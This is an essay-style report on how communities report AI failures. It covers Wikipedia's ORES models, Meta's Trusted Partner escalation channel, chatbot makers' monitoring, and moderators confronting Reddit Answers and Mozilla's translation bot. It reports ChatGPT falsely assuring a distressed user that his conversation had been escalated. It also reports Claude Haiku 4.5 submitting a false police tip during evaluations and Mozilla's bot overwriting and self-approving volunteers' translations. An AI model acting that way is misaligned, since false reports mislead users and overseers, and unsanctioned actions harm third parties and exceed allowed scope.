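Users usually report a symptom, which may not point to its cause. A user of another Wikipedia tool, which suggests articles that need links, reported that every fifth or sixth suggestion on Italian Wikipedia was about a porn actress and had no links to add. The ticket, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add-Link Suggests Irrelevant Pages with No Links to Add*, attributes this to differences in the parser, the software that reads a page's code. An engineer who took the complaint literally might have blocked a category of articles first. A good diagnosis doesn't guarantee a quick repair, and this ticket was still open despite its high priority.

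Soon after ORES launched, people reported that it was biased against anonymous editors. No single word caused the bias, so the engineers scored the same edits again, changing only the recorded author to an anonymous one. Their existing model, a linear support vector machine, then flagged nearly every edit as damaging. Gradient boosting, a method that combines many small decision trees, could still tell good edits from bad. The team had already been thinking of switching methods, and the complaint led it to test for a bias that it says it would probably have missed.

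On Spanish Wikipedia, the fault was in a bot that used the model's scores, so the engineers had nothing to repair in the model itself. Editors filled the ORES team's discussion pages with questions about why ORES was rejecting their edits, and the team was baffled until somebody mentioned PatruBOT. This volunteer's program automatically undid any edit that scored above a certain threshold, and the threshold was far too low. Spanish editors listed the bot's mistakes and agreed that it should stop, and an administrator blocked its account. A similar bot with a higher threshold took over in 2018.

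A complaint can also concern something the model missed. After vandalism that had stayed up on English Wikipedia made the news, developers added new bad words to the English models and rebuilt them, according to Wikimedia Phabricator.

### Portuguese and Basque: what counts as quality

ORES also estimated the quality of whole articles. This is harder to define than vandalism, and each Wikipedia has its own standards.

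Portuguese editors had been grading articles for years, and these old grades could serve as training data. The engineers first had to find out what the grades meant, because people, bots and templates had all helped assign them. They questioned GoEThe, the volunteer who had requested the model, and investigated until they were fairly confident that editors had applied one scale consistently. Another volunteer, He7d3r, wrote features for the model, which are the measurable properties it bases its predictions on. These features came from a list of words that Portuguese editors treat with suspicion, such as *visionário* ("visionary") and *brilhante* ("brilliant"). He7d3r could both explain the community's taste in prose and turn it into code, so the engineers gave this volunteer access to one of their servers.

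Basque Wikipedia had a draft scale for grading articles but no past grades. A volunteer and the engineers used rough signs of quality, such as length, to pick a varied sample of articles, which they loaded into a labelling tool that used the Basque scale. After the model had been in use for a year, the volunteer noticed that it put too much weight on category links, which file an article under a topic. At the volunteer's request, the engineers removed them from the model's inputs and retrained it. Its formal test scores fell slightly, but editors said that its ratings now matched their judgement better.

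Both results could be correct. Carefully maintained articles probably have more category links, so counting the links helps a model reproduce the grades in a test set. But adding links to a poor article doesn't improve it, and editors who use the ratings every day will come across poor articles with many links. If the engineers had accepted only changes that raised the test score, they would have rejected this one. OpenAI did the opposite with its flattering model, trusting its figures over its testers' impressions.

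The Basque evidence is still limited. The editors reported their verdict without making a blind comparison, and at least one of them had asked for the change. The evidence supports the modest conclusion that a small drop in a formal score is not enough reason to reject a request from people who know the subject.

Before Dutch editors had a quality model, many objected that an algorithm could not measure what they valued and that a model made for English would not suit them. The editors agreed to a trial after learning that the model would use their own grades and scale, and that each editor could choose whether to switch it on.

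### Turning a need into a number

Patrollers want to catch most of the damage while reading as few edits as possible. To build this into a tool, an engineer has to choose a threshold, the score above which the tool flags an edit for review. Three measures describe the result:

- Recall is the share of all damaging edits that the tool flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged edits that really are damaging.
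- Filter rate is the share of all edits that the tool does not flag, so patrollers can skip them.

Toolmakers could ask ORES for the threshold with the highest filter rate that still kept recall at or above 0.75. For English Wikipedia, Halfaker and Geiger give a threshold of about 0.3, with a recall of 0.751, a precision of 0.215 and a filter rate of 0.88.

Suppose 10,000 edits come in. The tool filters out 88% of them and leaves 1,200 to read. Of these, 21.5%, or about 258, are damaging, and the other 942 are false positives. The 258 are 75.1% of all the damaging edits, so there are about 344 in total, and patrollers miss about 86 of them.

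A patroller might reply that missing a quarter of the damage is too much. Wikimedia Phabricator's *More/better model information and "threshold optimizations"*, which Halfaker wrote in August 2017, gives figures for a higher recall target on the same Wikipedia. Reaching a recall of 0.901 required lowering the threshold to about 0.09, which reduced precision to 0.134 and the filter rate to 0.77. The table applies both settings to 10,000 edits.

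| Recall | Edits to read | Damaging edits found | False positives | Damaging edits missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.751 | 1,200 | 258 | 942 | 86 |
| 0.901 | 2,300 | 308 | 1,992 | 34 |

The comparison is approximate because the figures may come from different versions of the model. It suggests that patrollers would read 1,100 more edits to find about 50 more damaging ones, or about 22 extra edits for each additional damaging one. An engineer can calculate this ratio, but the patrollers know how many volunteers they have and how much harm a missed edit does.

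A bot that undoes edits without human review needs a different target, such as the highest recall available at a precision of at least 0.9. PatruBOT's error was, roughly, using a threshold suited to choosing edits for a person to read. Halfaker warned that a score of 0.955 does not mean a 95.5% chance that the edit is damaging. Learning what a threshold does in practice requires testing it on edits whose correct labels are known.

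The three measures would also be the same whether the 942 false positives were spread evenly among editors or fell mostly on anonymous ones. Somebody has to notice such a pattern and ask for the figures by group.

At first the ORES team set three thresholds in advance, which roughly meant "needs review", "likely damaging" and "almost certainly damaging". The designers of a new page for filtering recent edits then needed eight more. Halfaker built the request system so that he would not have to retrain the models whenever someone wanted another threshold.

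### What replaced ORES

The Wikimedia Foundation has replaced ORES with Lift Wing, a newer system for hosting models. It moved the old damage and good-faith models there but stopped developing them, and it now favours the Revert Risk models, which predict whether other editors will undo an edit. Patrollers still depend on the service, and Wikimedia Phabricator records a failure in February 2026 that affected the filtering of recent edits.

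The main argument for the change is that it can reach more wikis. Years of building a separate set of models for each wiki had covered only about 33 of some 330, and a small team could not keep hundreds of models up to date. The "language-agnostic" version of Revert Risk works across languages, so even a community without someone like Rotpunkt can have it. In 2025 the Foundation finished adding it to the filters on a list of 20 wikis that included the Hausa, Swahili and Bengali Wikipedias, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *[Epic] Recent Changes ORES Enabled Revert Risk Powered Filters Rollout Plan*. A later plan on Wikimedia Phabricator covers every wiki that lacks the older models.

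The developers still make some adjustments for individual wikis. They first chose one threshold, 0.95, for all wikis because separate ones could be hard to maintain, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add revertrisk-language-agnostic to RecentChanges filters*. By the 2025 rollout, they were calculating a threshold for each wiki. On Wikimedia Phabricator, a contributor doubted that the general model would suit Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database, whose old models differed from those of other wikis. In 2026, engineers were working on Revert Risk predictions specifically for Wikidata, according to Wikimedia Phabricator.

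Communities also lost ways to correct the model and investigate its mistakes. A model without a list of Italian words cannot mistake "ha" for laughter, but Italian editors then have no list to correct. Predicting whether someone will undo an edit also blurs the distinction between vandalism and honest mistakes, which patrollers had asked for. The engineers left the what-if test and the threshold requests out of the service that bridged the two systems because they saw no sign in their logs that anyone relied on them. That was reasonable for a small team, but people may need a tool for investigating complaints even if they use it only a few times a year.

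### Do the steps work for a large language model?

The early steps are almost the same for a chatbot. The health worker in the invented clinic example could keep a page of the chatbot's odd replies, group them as the Italian editors did, and explain what "the baby is on the road" means in her district. She would need to save the exact message and reply, because a language model can answer the same message differently each time. For the same reason, one good answer after a repair is only weak evidence that the repair worked.

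Restating the complaint for an engineer is harder because a language model has no list of informal words to edit. The engineer can still use the what-if test by resending the woman's message with "labour has started" in place of the local phrase. If the advice about traffic disappears, the phrase was the problem. If it remains, the fault may be in the chatbot's instructions or a translation step.

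The quickest fix is usually to change the prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each message. The clinic could add a line explaining the phrase. This might take minutes, but it would help only this chatbot, and the model may not follow every line once there are hundreds. A glossary keeps local phrases and their meanings in a separate file and adds only the relevant ones to each request, as some farm advice services do for dialect words. It is the closest equivalent to ORES's word list because the health worker can read and correct it herself.

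The clinic could also put a filter in front of the model that sends any message containing the phrase to a midwife. It would produce some false positives, such as a message about a toddler who really is on the road, but a midwife would be unlikely to object to reading it. A filter based on a classifier raises the patrollers' question again, with much higher stakes. A recall of 0.75 may be tolerable for vandalism that another reader can undo later, but in a maternity service it would mean missing one emergency in four.

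Retraining could teach the model the phrase along with its variants and misspellings, and might help other clinics in the district. But it takes longer and may change replies unrelated to childbirth. A sensible clinic would therefore start with a prompt, glossary or filter, and also report the problem to the developer. If it only makes the local fix, the developer may never learn of the failure, and the clinic in the next town will have to discover it again.

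After any of these repairs, the clinic should test the original message several times, along with variants and ordinary messages that should not trigger the new rule, like the harmless Hungarian paragraph. It should run these tests in the language of the complaint and repeat them whenever the developer updates the model.

The clinic's main disadvantage compared with Rotpunkt is that it has less access to the people who can change the model. The engineers he worked with had asked for their model's mistakes and could rebuild it themselves. Halfaker and Geiger contrast ORES with COMPAS, a commercial system that scores defendants for American courts. The COMPAS vendor controlled everything from the training data to the screen on which judges saw the scores, and a court that wanted the model retrained on other data had to buy that as an extra service. A clinic that rents a language model has more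 freedom than those courts because it can write its own prompts, glossaries and filters. But it depends on the company to change the model itself, and that company may have millions of other users and no one assigned to read the clinic's list.

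## Do company liaison channels work?

A clinic with a list of its chatbot's mistakes needs someone at the developer to read it. Social media companies faced the same problem earlier, and some opened escalation channels for selected outside organisations. The best documented is Meta's Trusted Partner programme. By Meta's own figures, a typical report gets an answer within a day. But about a fifth of cases take longer than five days, Meta doesn't publish how often it acts on a report, and some partners have found it quicker to message an employee they know. Chatbot developers appear to offer affected communities nothing comparable.

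### From a report to a reply

Suppose a human rights group finds a Facebook post that shows an activist's photograph, name and number plate, with a caption telling readers that they know what to do. The group reports the post to Meta by email or through a form in the app, and gets an automatic acknowledgement. A partner described a similar post in Internews' *Safety at Stake* (2023), a review of Meta's Trusted Partner programme.

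The report goes to Meta's Global Escalations team, which works around the clock and first decides which reports are most urgent. Anything that might lead to imminent harm goes to the top of the queue. The team also considers whether the country is in crisis or close to an election, and which of Meta's rules the post may break. If the post isn't in English, the team brings in a native speaker. A specialist helps with suspected misinformation, and the Content Policy team helps with unclear cases.

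Once these teams agree, Meta can remove or restore a post or an account, disable a hashtag, or warn other staff about a trend. It then tells the partner what it did. Meta told Internews in February 2023 that it did not use automation to assess these reports, so a partner could expect a person to read them.

Some reports to Meta probably went unseen, because it accepted emails only from addresses on an approved list and sent no error notice when it rejected others. Internews, which reports on many countries, could register only six addresses. At another organisation, the only person on the list had left, and their successor discovered this just before an election. The form inside the app avoided this problem, but staff had to use their personal accounts, and many refused or agreed only reluctantly because they feared for their privacy and safety.

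The channel also gives partners a role in removal decisions that ordinary users don't have when they report content. Meta removes certain false claims only when expert partners judge them likely to contribute to imminent violence. The decision is therefore supposed to draw on the partner's local knowledge, much as the repair to ORES drew on Rotpunkt's knowledge of Italian.

Partners told Internews that Meta often disregarded their local knowledge. One said that Meta was not interested when they tried to explain that "go kiss him" meant "go kill him" in the local conflict. Another had reported posts that falsely linked a man to the Islamic State group, including one with a doctored photograph. Meta replied that the posts broke no rules. It took them down only after the man was murdered and the partner sent a news article about his death.

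Internews kept its sources anonymous, so outsiders can't check these accounts against Meta's records. If the accounts are accurate, Meta received both reports but made the wrong decision on each, and a faster channel would only have sped up those decisions.

### Who may join

According to Meta's website, the network had over 400 organisations and individuals in 113 countries in mid-2022. The count of 465 organisations in 122 countries is from February 2023. According to Internews, that left 73 countries without a partner of their own.

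Meta looks for groups that have experience monitoring social media, want to learn its rules, and represent marginalised people whom harmful content affects disproportionately. The groups must be non-profit and free of direct government control. Meta makes some exceptions, for instance where a government restricts NGOs so severely that a group can register only as a business. It checks candidates against company records, local news, lawsuits and sanctions lists. It stopped admitting partners for 18 months, and when it resumed in 2022 it added a trial period with a review after three to six months.

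These checks make sense, since a hostile government would want a fast way to remove its critics' posts. But Internews' *Private Tech Sector Engagement with Global Civil Society* (2022), based on interviews with about 30 experts in 24 countries, found that companies did not disclose how they chose partners and held most of their discussions with civil society in English. This favours organisations with international contacts over village groups that work in local languages. The same study found Meta more responsive than other platforms, so the criticisms of its channel don't show that it was the worst.

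Many people depend on each partner. Most countries in the programme have only one or two, and activists and journalists who can't reach Meta themselves take their problems to these partners. Meta does not pay for this work, although it says it has donated to roughly half of its partners in Latin America, Asia, Africa and the Middle East since 2021. Aid agencies have often paid for the staff time instead. Internews names several, including USAID, which the US government closed in 2025.

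Some partners wanted Meta to pay them, while others worried that taking its money would make the company harder to criticise. That worry seems reasonable, because the 2022 study found that some partners already avoided antagonising companies for fear of losing access or funding.

### What partners told Internews

Internews first planned its review as a joint project with Meta, which agreed and then withdrew in 2022. Internews went ahead without Meta and used interviews, surveys and informal conversations to hear from 24 partners, about 5% of the total. They came from every major region of the world. Internews is also a partner and included its own experience.

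Internews could approach only organisations it already knew, because Meta keeps the membership list confidential and declined to tell partners about the review. Partners with a grievance may also have been more eager to talk. The review is good evidence that particular failures happened, but these weaknesses in the sample mean it can't establish how common they were among all 465 partners.

Some reports got an answer the same day, while similar ones took months. Almost all the partners interviewed had waited more than a month for at least one reply, and more than a third had waited several months. Internews itself sent a report on 21 June 2022 about hate speech, misinformation and incitement against LGBT people. The company replied 232 days later, on 8 February 2023, that the posts broke no rule. Almost every partner had also sent reports that received only the automatic acknowledgement.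 Two partners had stopped using the channel because of the delays.

The delays were dangerous because partners were using the channel in emergencies. Every interviewee who had submitted reports had used it at least once for something they believed would lead to imminent harm. Meta had not designed or staffed the channel for emergencies, but according to Internews, partners had no other channel for them. Meta pointed out that it ran a separate channel for human rights defenders facing security risks.

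Ukraine was the exception. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukrainian partners usually heard back within 24 hours about posts they wanted removed. Harder cases, such as an official page that occupying forces had taken over, took 48 to 72 hours. Replies had not been this quick before the invasion. Partners in Ethiopia, where there was also a war, sent similar reports through the same channel and regularly waited weeks or months.

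Both countries used the same channel, so its design can't explain this difference. Internews attributes it to how much staff time Meta assigned, which seems the most likely reason, though Meta has not confirmed it. Meta's stated triage rules prioritise countries in crisis, which should have put Ethiopia near the top as well. The comparison depends on very few organisations, since Meta has at most a handful of partners in each country. Still, it shows that Meta could answer within three days when it chose to.

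Outside Ukraine, the partners with the best experiences were those who went around the channel. One partner, in a country that Meta treated as a high priority, regularly got problems solved the same day by messaging contacts on Signal. In another case, an urgent report had received no answer after 12 days, so the partner emailed Meta staff directly. Meta resolved the problem 40 days after the original report.

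One partner's results improved dramatically in 2022, when Meta appointed a new contact person for the country. The previous contact came from elsewhere, did not understand the local issues, and often ignored messages. The new one understood the reports, asked for more details over WhatsApp, and offered to follow up on them inside the company. The formal channel stayed the same, but the partner now had a capable trust and safety liaison.

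This arrangement makes a country's access depend on one employee keeping their job. When Meta announced layoffs, one partner considered writing to Mark Zuckerberg to ask him not to lay off their contact. The arrangement is also unfair to groups that don't know anyone at Meta, and it may distort the company's records, because problems solved over Signal may not get a case number.

Meta disputed the overall findings. It said the sample was too small to represent the programme, the pandemic had reduced its capacity from 2019 to 2021, and unclear reports took longer to process. It generally expected to deal with a report in one to five days. Almost all the partners Internews asked agreed that replies had become faster since 2021. One partner that sent many reports said most now got an answer within five days, but about 20% still took weeks or got no answer.

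Meta also told Internews that the channel received about 1,000 reports a month and that more than 50 people worked on the programme, but did not say how much of their time it took. It declined to provide response rates, average response times or internal targets. In its comments on transparency, Meta said that data protection law prevented it from sharing what it had done about other users. Internews correctly replied that it had asked only for averages, which contain no information about individual users. Meta later published some of those averages.

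### What Meta has measured since

The figures followed a case before the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions. In May 2023 a Facebook user posted a video of people trying to break into a cell at a police station in Haiti and threatening the suspected gang member inside. A Trusted Partner reported it 11 days later, and Meta took another eight days to remove it.

In December 2023 the Oversight Board overturned the removal. It agreed that the video broke Meta's rule on violence and incitement. A majority thought that prompt removal would have been right, but that after nearly three weeks the danger had faded enough for the video's news value to justify leaving it up. The Board recommended that Meta assess how quickly and effectively it responded to Trusted Partners. Meta agreed to do this "in full", according to its *Haitian Police Station Video*.

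The programme's staff were responsible for only eight of the 19 days. No Trusted Partner reported the video for the first 11 days, perhaps because none had seen it. An escalation channel can't speed up a response until an intermediary notices the problem.

On a page it updated in February 2025, Meta compared the second quarters of 2022 and 2024.

| Measure | April–June 2022 | April–June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
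| Pieces of content reported | over 11,800 | over 49,200 |
| Cases resolved within five days | 69% | 81% |
| Median time to a final reply | 1.02 days | 0.87 days |
| Pieces sent for further policy review | over 40 | over 600 |

These are real improvements, especially as the volume of reports had quadrupled. They are also compatible with most of what partners told Internews. Half of the replies took longer than the median, and the median doesn't show how much longer, so a reply after 232 days affects it no more than one after two days.

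The share of cases resolved within five days is more useful to a partner deciding whether to rely on the channel. In 2024, 19% of cases missed that limit, close to the proportion that the frequent reporter had complained about. The number of late cases probably rose even as their share fell, because there were many more reports. If the average case contained the same number of posts in both years, about two and a half times as many cases were late in 2024 as in 2022.

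The Board asked about more than speed, but Meta's figures don't show how often a partner's report led it to remove or restore anything. Meta also counts a quick refusal as a resolved case. If it had decided in two days that the posts about the murdered man broke no rule, the case would have improved its results.

The policy reviews are the best sign in the published data that these channels work. Meta sent about one in 300 reported items to its policy team in 2022 and about one in 80 in 2024. So more of the partners' knowledge was reaching people who could change a rule, although Meta does not say how many rules changed as a result.

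Meta also reported that each of five world regions had improved on the five-day measure. But a region is too large to show a gap like the one between Ukraine and Ethiopia. Meta's "Asia" stretches from Turkey to Japan, so prompt replies in one country could easily hide slow ones in another. Publishing figures by country might identify partners in countries that have only one or two. It would be safer to publish them by major language, and Meta could leave out the smallest groups.

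### Fewer people to call

The published figures stop in mid-2024, and Meta has since changed how it moderates. In March 2026 it announced that more advanced AI models would take on more of the work. *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, by Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, reports that Meta said the models could do this in 98% of the languages people use online. APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* reports that Meta announced 8,000 job cuts in May, including jobs on its integrity teams, which deal with abuse and manipulation.

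The *Financial Times* reported in June that Meta wanted AI to handle more than 90% of the review work for certain types of content by the end of the year (cited in The News International, *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI*, 2026). The newspaper also reported that language models had already taken over roughly half of the requests for human review (cited in The Decoder, *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*).

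In November, a Meta employee told Aisha Down of the *Guardian* about "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff, as quoted in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026). Another had repeatedly tried to reach certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed, according to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Employees also said that the AI systems struggled with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and took down posts that should have stayed up.

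One employee added that even people who knew someone at Meta now found it very hard to reach anyone able to help, especially with a nuanced case. Many Trusted Partners had relied on such contacts to get around the slow formal channel. Meta has published nothing since the cuts showing whether the formal channel has slowed down too. It has probably been affected, since the escalations team needs native speakers and policy specialists to assess difficult reports.

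Meta rejected the criticism and called claims of political bias baseless. It said that in its latest tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing its rules and found 10% more violations. It also said that users could appeal.

Repro Uncensored, a group that documents online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). The monthly rate rose about sixfold. But the group can count only the cases it learns about, and it may have heard about more of them as it became better known. Some of the takedowns may also have been correct. The increase therefore doesn't measure the new systems' error rate, though it is a reason to examine them.

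Repro Uncensored, an intermediary, has got dozens of accounts reinstated, according to CIVICUS Lens' *Fundamental rights are not optional for technology companies* (2026). It also campaigns and takes legal action, and CIVICUS interviewed its director about a case against Meta in the Netherlands. Groups that can't get an answer through a company's own channel may increasingly turn to courts and journalists.

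### What an average can hide

Meta's 13% is an average, and an average can improve while accuracy in one language gets much worse. Suppose a platform checks 950,000 posts in languages with plenty of training data and 50,000 in a single low-resource language, and human reviewers make mistakes on 5% of the posts in each group. The table shows one way an AI system could make 13% fewer mistakes overall than the reviewers.

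| Posts | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| 950,000 in well-supported languages | 47,500 (5%) | 36,000 (3.8%) |
| 50,000 in the low-resource language | 2,500 (5%) | 7,500 (15%) |
| All 1,000,000 | 50,000 (5%) | 43,500 (4.35%) |

The company could truthfully announce 13% fewer mistakes even though speakers of the low-resource language would experience three times as many as before, because those speakers make up too small a share of the total to affect the result much. The same can happen within a language if a system handles ordinary posts well but misreads satire, a dialect, or slurs that a community has reclaimed.

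These numbers are invented, and the truth could be the opposite. Where a company has few reviewers who know a language, as Facebook did in Myanmar, a good language model may well make fewer mistakes than they do. Aswad and three fellow co-chairs of the Oversight Board thought the change could improve moderation in low-resource languages and reduce false positives. But they warned that AI systems still struggled with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and urged Meta to publish test results for its models across cultures and conflict zones.

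Results for each language would do much to settle the matter. Meta could probably calculate them, since it presumably knows the language of the posts in its tests. It would also need to explain who the human reviewers were, because beating a fluent reviewer who knows the country is much more impressive than beating someone who relies on a translation tool. The claim to cover 98% of languages doesn't show how well the system performs in each one, because a system can process a language and still do badly in it.

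Trusted Partners could help Meta find languages that its new system handles badly. If the system began to remove harmless posts in Amharic, complaints from Ethiopian partners would pile up, as corrections to "ha" did on Italian Wikipedia. Someone at Meta would have to sort the reports by language and notice the pattern, which is harder with fewer staff. The partners would also have to believe that reporting was still worth their time.

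### What chatbot makers have instead

Human rights groups can come across threatening posts on Facebook, but they can't see other people's chatbot conversations, so chatbot makers depend more on their own monitoring than Facebook does. OpenAI's monitoring has the best public documentation.

OpenAI escalates a conversation for deeper investigation if it shows signs of potentially serious real-world harm, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*. This stage is for a limited number of cases and uses structured criteria to assess risk. If there is an imminent and credible risk to other people, the company notifies the police. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The criteria are flexible because someone planning violence may never tell ChatGPT the target, method and time.

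The human part of this system seems small. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that has millions of messages to search and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones. A group that small almost certainly lacks fluent readers of some of the languages people use with ChatGPT. It would have to rely on classifiers or machine translation for many conversations, and both could easily miss a threat as indirect as "go kiss him".

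OpenAI said in October 2026 that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. It gave no breakdown, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether the system works outside English-speaking countries or how many referrals were justified.

This system passes information about dangerous users from the company to the police. Even a perfect version would not do the job of a liaison channel, because the health worker in the clinic needs to tell the company about a faulty model.

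The case of Allan Brooks shows how hard it can be for an individual to report a problem to an AI developer. In May 2025, nearly a month of conversations with ChatGPT convinced Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands. When he realised what had happened, he told the chatbot that OpenAI needed to know. It replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally", and later assured him that his distress had automatically triggered a critical alert. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed more than a million words of the conversations and found that these assurances were false. ChatGPT could not start a human review or detect whether any automatic system had flagged the chat.

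Futurism reported that Brooks also contacted OpenAI's support staff several times and that their response did not help. His case got attention after Kashmir Hill of the *New York Times* wrote about him and put him in touch with Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher. Adler ran OpenAI's safety tools on the transcripts, and they repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. So a journalist and a former employee acted as liaisons, but months too late to help Brooks. A false promise to escalate may be worse than no channel, because users who believe the promise have no reason to try anything else.

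Sometimes the developer has to give the warning. *Investigating Unintended Model Actions in Our Evaluations and Internal Use* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic called the overall impact of the incidents minimal. But the company took two months to detect and report the tip, a delay that the police called "unacceptable", according to *Fortune*'s *After Anthropic's Claude AI Submits a False Tip...* (2026).

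The Philadelphia police had not chosen to use Claude, and they probably could not have known that a model wrote the tip. A channel for incoming complaints would therefore have done little good. Anthropic had to notice the action in its own records and then find the right people to tell. After the incidents, it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This should prevent similar incidents in those evaluations, but it won't speed up the warning when a model does something unexpected elsewhere.

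No chatbot maker appears to have publicly documented a standing channel where organisations representing affected communities can report a model's failures and expect an answer. OpenAI comes closest in particular fields. It consults mental health experts, and in November 2026 its *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a tool for detecting child abuse images, resources for developers and support for police investigators. These arrangements usefully connect the company with specialists, but they aren't a place to report that a chatbot misunderstands women in labour. Meta also makes a chatbot, but describes its Trusted Partner channel as a route for reporting content and accounts on Facebook and Instagram.

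Companies may have private arrangements, since even Meta keeps its list of partners confidential. A large client can probably reach an engineer through its contract, but a community group can't use a channel it doesn't know about.

Copying Meta's programme would solve only part of the problem. Meta can close a case by removing one post, but a chatbot maker that receives a report about a bad reply has to change the chatbot itself. If the company adopted Meta's five-day measure, it could meet the target by promptly thanking the health worker, without fixing the chatbot.

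## What do community moderators contribute?

Community moderators know their community's rules, what words mean there, which sources members trust, and who could get hurt. A developer can't easily learn these things from outside. But moderators rarely control the AI features that companies place in their communities. In autumn 2025, moderators of medical forums on Reddit and volunteer translators at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, asked for a way to switch such a feature off. Neither organisation offered one in reply. Wikipedia's editors had more success in June 2025, when their objections led the Wikimedia Foundation to pause a trial of AI-written summaries within days.

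### What moderators know

An outsider who reads a community's written rules learns only part of what its members will accept. On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue with it. The rules ban AI-generated comments, but the moderators don't oppose research on AI. They had helped more than a dozen research teams, according to Administrata, and they found an OpenAI experiment acceptable because it used an offline archive of the forum.

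When the English version of Thunderbird, Mozilla's email program, changed "Junk" to "Spam", a contributor added a note about it to the English help article. Mozilla's translation bot copied the note into its Italian draft, where it made no sense, and an Italian volunteer removed it. Someone suggested marking such passages so that the bot would skip them. In kelimutu's *Community call* (2025), a discussion thread on Mozilla's support site, the contributor who wrote the note asked how someone writing in English would know when to do this. The writer would have to know what every other language version already calls the same thing.

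Some moderators are also experts in their forum's subject. Science News' *Meet three moderators fighting disinformation on Reddit's largest coronavirus forum* introduces a biotech researcher, an anthropologist who studies online health communities, and a student of medicine and molecular biology. Two former moderators of r/canning, a home food preservation forum, had science-related master's degrees, according to HITB's *Reddit faces content quality concerns after its Great Mod Purge*. They could explain, with sources, how badly canned food can cause fatal botulism. A model that summarises popular posts may not reliably tell a tested recipe from a dangerous one.

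Moderators may also be the first to notice when somebody is trying to influence a model. Moderators of r/biohackers told TechSpot that sellers of peptides and hormone treatments were planting posts in the forum so that AI search tools would repeat them. One such post can look like a happy customer's story, but a moderator who reads the forum every day is better able to notice dozens of them.

Moderators can write rules, remove posts, ban members, and pin warnings, but these powers don't let them remove a feature that the company running the platform has built into its app. The company can also remove moderators. In 2023, after both r/canning moderators refused to end a protest against Reddit, the company removed them, saying they had broken its code of conduct.

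### Reddit Answers in a medical forum

Reddit Answers is a chatbot that answers questions using Reddit users' posts. In October 2025, a healthcare worker posted in r/FamilyMedicine and saw a link to one of the chatbot's answers under the post, according to 404 Media's *Reddit's AI Suggests Users Try Heroin*. The link was titled "Approaches to pain management without opioids". The first post cited in the answer urged people to stop their prescribed medicines and take high doses of kratom, a herbal extract that is illegal in some American states. The US Food and Drug Administration warns that kratom can cause liver damage, seizures and addiction.

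The healthcare worker then asked Reddit Answers about medical uses of heroin. One answer warned about addiction and linked to crisis services. Another linked to a post by someone who said heroin had saved their life and encouraged others to use it instead of prescribed medicines. Slashdot's *Reddit Mod Warns 'Do Not Trust' AI-Powered 'Reddit Answers'* (2025) quotes the complaint at length. In response to a question about fever in newborns, Reddit Answers gave some correct steps and some potentially dangerous ones, according to Engadget's *Moderators call for AI controls after Reddit Answers suggests heroin*. Engadget calls the person who raised the alarm a moderator, while 404 Media says only that they were a user of a forum about moderation.

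The complaint was that the chatbot's advice could harm people, which any doctor reading it would have noticed, and that readers could easily assume r/FamilyMedicine endorsed the advice because it appeared inside the forum. An engineer who tested the answers one at a time would probably have missed the second problem, since it came from where the app displayed them.

Moderators of other health forums joined in. They could not turn the feature off in their communities, and because they had no way to flag bad answers to Reddit, they made the problem public. The original complaint asked Reddit to disable the feature in medical and mental health forums or let moderators opt out, and to filter health questions better. The Italian editors who corrected ORES had a much easier task because its engineers had asked them to report its mistakes.

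Reddit reacted within days. One of its employees told the moderators that the company had changed where Answers appeared "based on this feedback". A spokesperson told 404 Media that "Related Answers" on sensitive topics would no longer appear on the pages of individual posts. Reddit credited the moderators, but their complaints and the journalists' questions arrived in the same week, so it's hard to know which mattered more.

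The announced change addressed the appearance of endorsement but not necessarily the bad advice. The kratom answer had appeared under a post without anyone asking for it, and hiding such links would prevent that. But the heroin answers came from a question someone had typed in, so the same question could still have produced them. Reddit did not say which topics it counted as sensitive, and it had not replied to Engadget's question about this by the time Engadget published.

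The moderators of r/FamilyMedicine used their only tool, a pinned announcement, to tell members that they "do NOT and CANNOT endorse Reddit Answers" and to ask them to disregard anything in it. The announcement stayed up after Reddit's change. It may have protected people who read it, but someone who found the chatbot through another part of Reddit would never have seen it.

### Mozilla's bot and the Japanese translators

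On Mozilla's support site, volunteers translate help articles for Firefox and other products from English. Each language has its own team, usually with a locale leader, whose job is much like a forum moderator's. Locale leaders and reviewers agree on a style guide, which Mozilla calls "the golden standard" for everyone who translates into that language.

In August 2025 Mozilla announced that it would machine-translate the articles. It turned the system on for Italian and Spanish in September and for Japanese on 22 October. Thirteen days later the Japanese locale leader, who uses the name marsf and had volunteered for more than 20 years, announced the end of the Japanese support community. *Japanese Mozilla volunteer translation team disbands as AI translation destroyed their work* reproduces the announcement, which lists these objections:

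- The bot ignored the team's translation guidelines and its existing adaptations for Japanese readers.
- It approved its own translations of archived articles immediately.
- It approved its updates to other articles after 72 hours, which left the team no work on which to train newcomers.
- It had overwritten more than 300 articles on the live site, without a trial on a test server first.
- It was running "without our acceptance, without controls, without communications".

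The leader called this "mass destruction of our work", resigned, and forbade Mozilla from using his translations to train the bot or any other AI. Other Japanese volunteers remained free to continue on their own. Linuxiac's *AI Controversy Forces End of Mozilla's Japanese SUMO Community*, published the next day, noted that Mozilla had not yet made an official statement.

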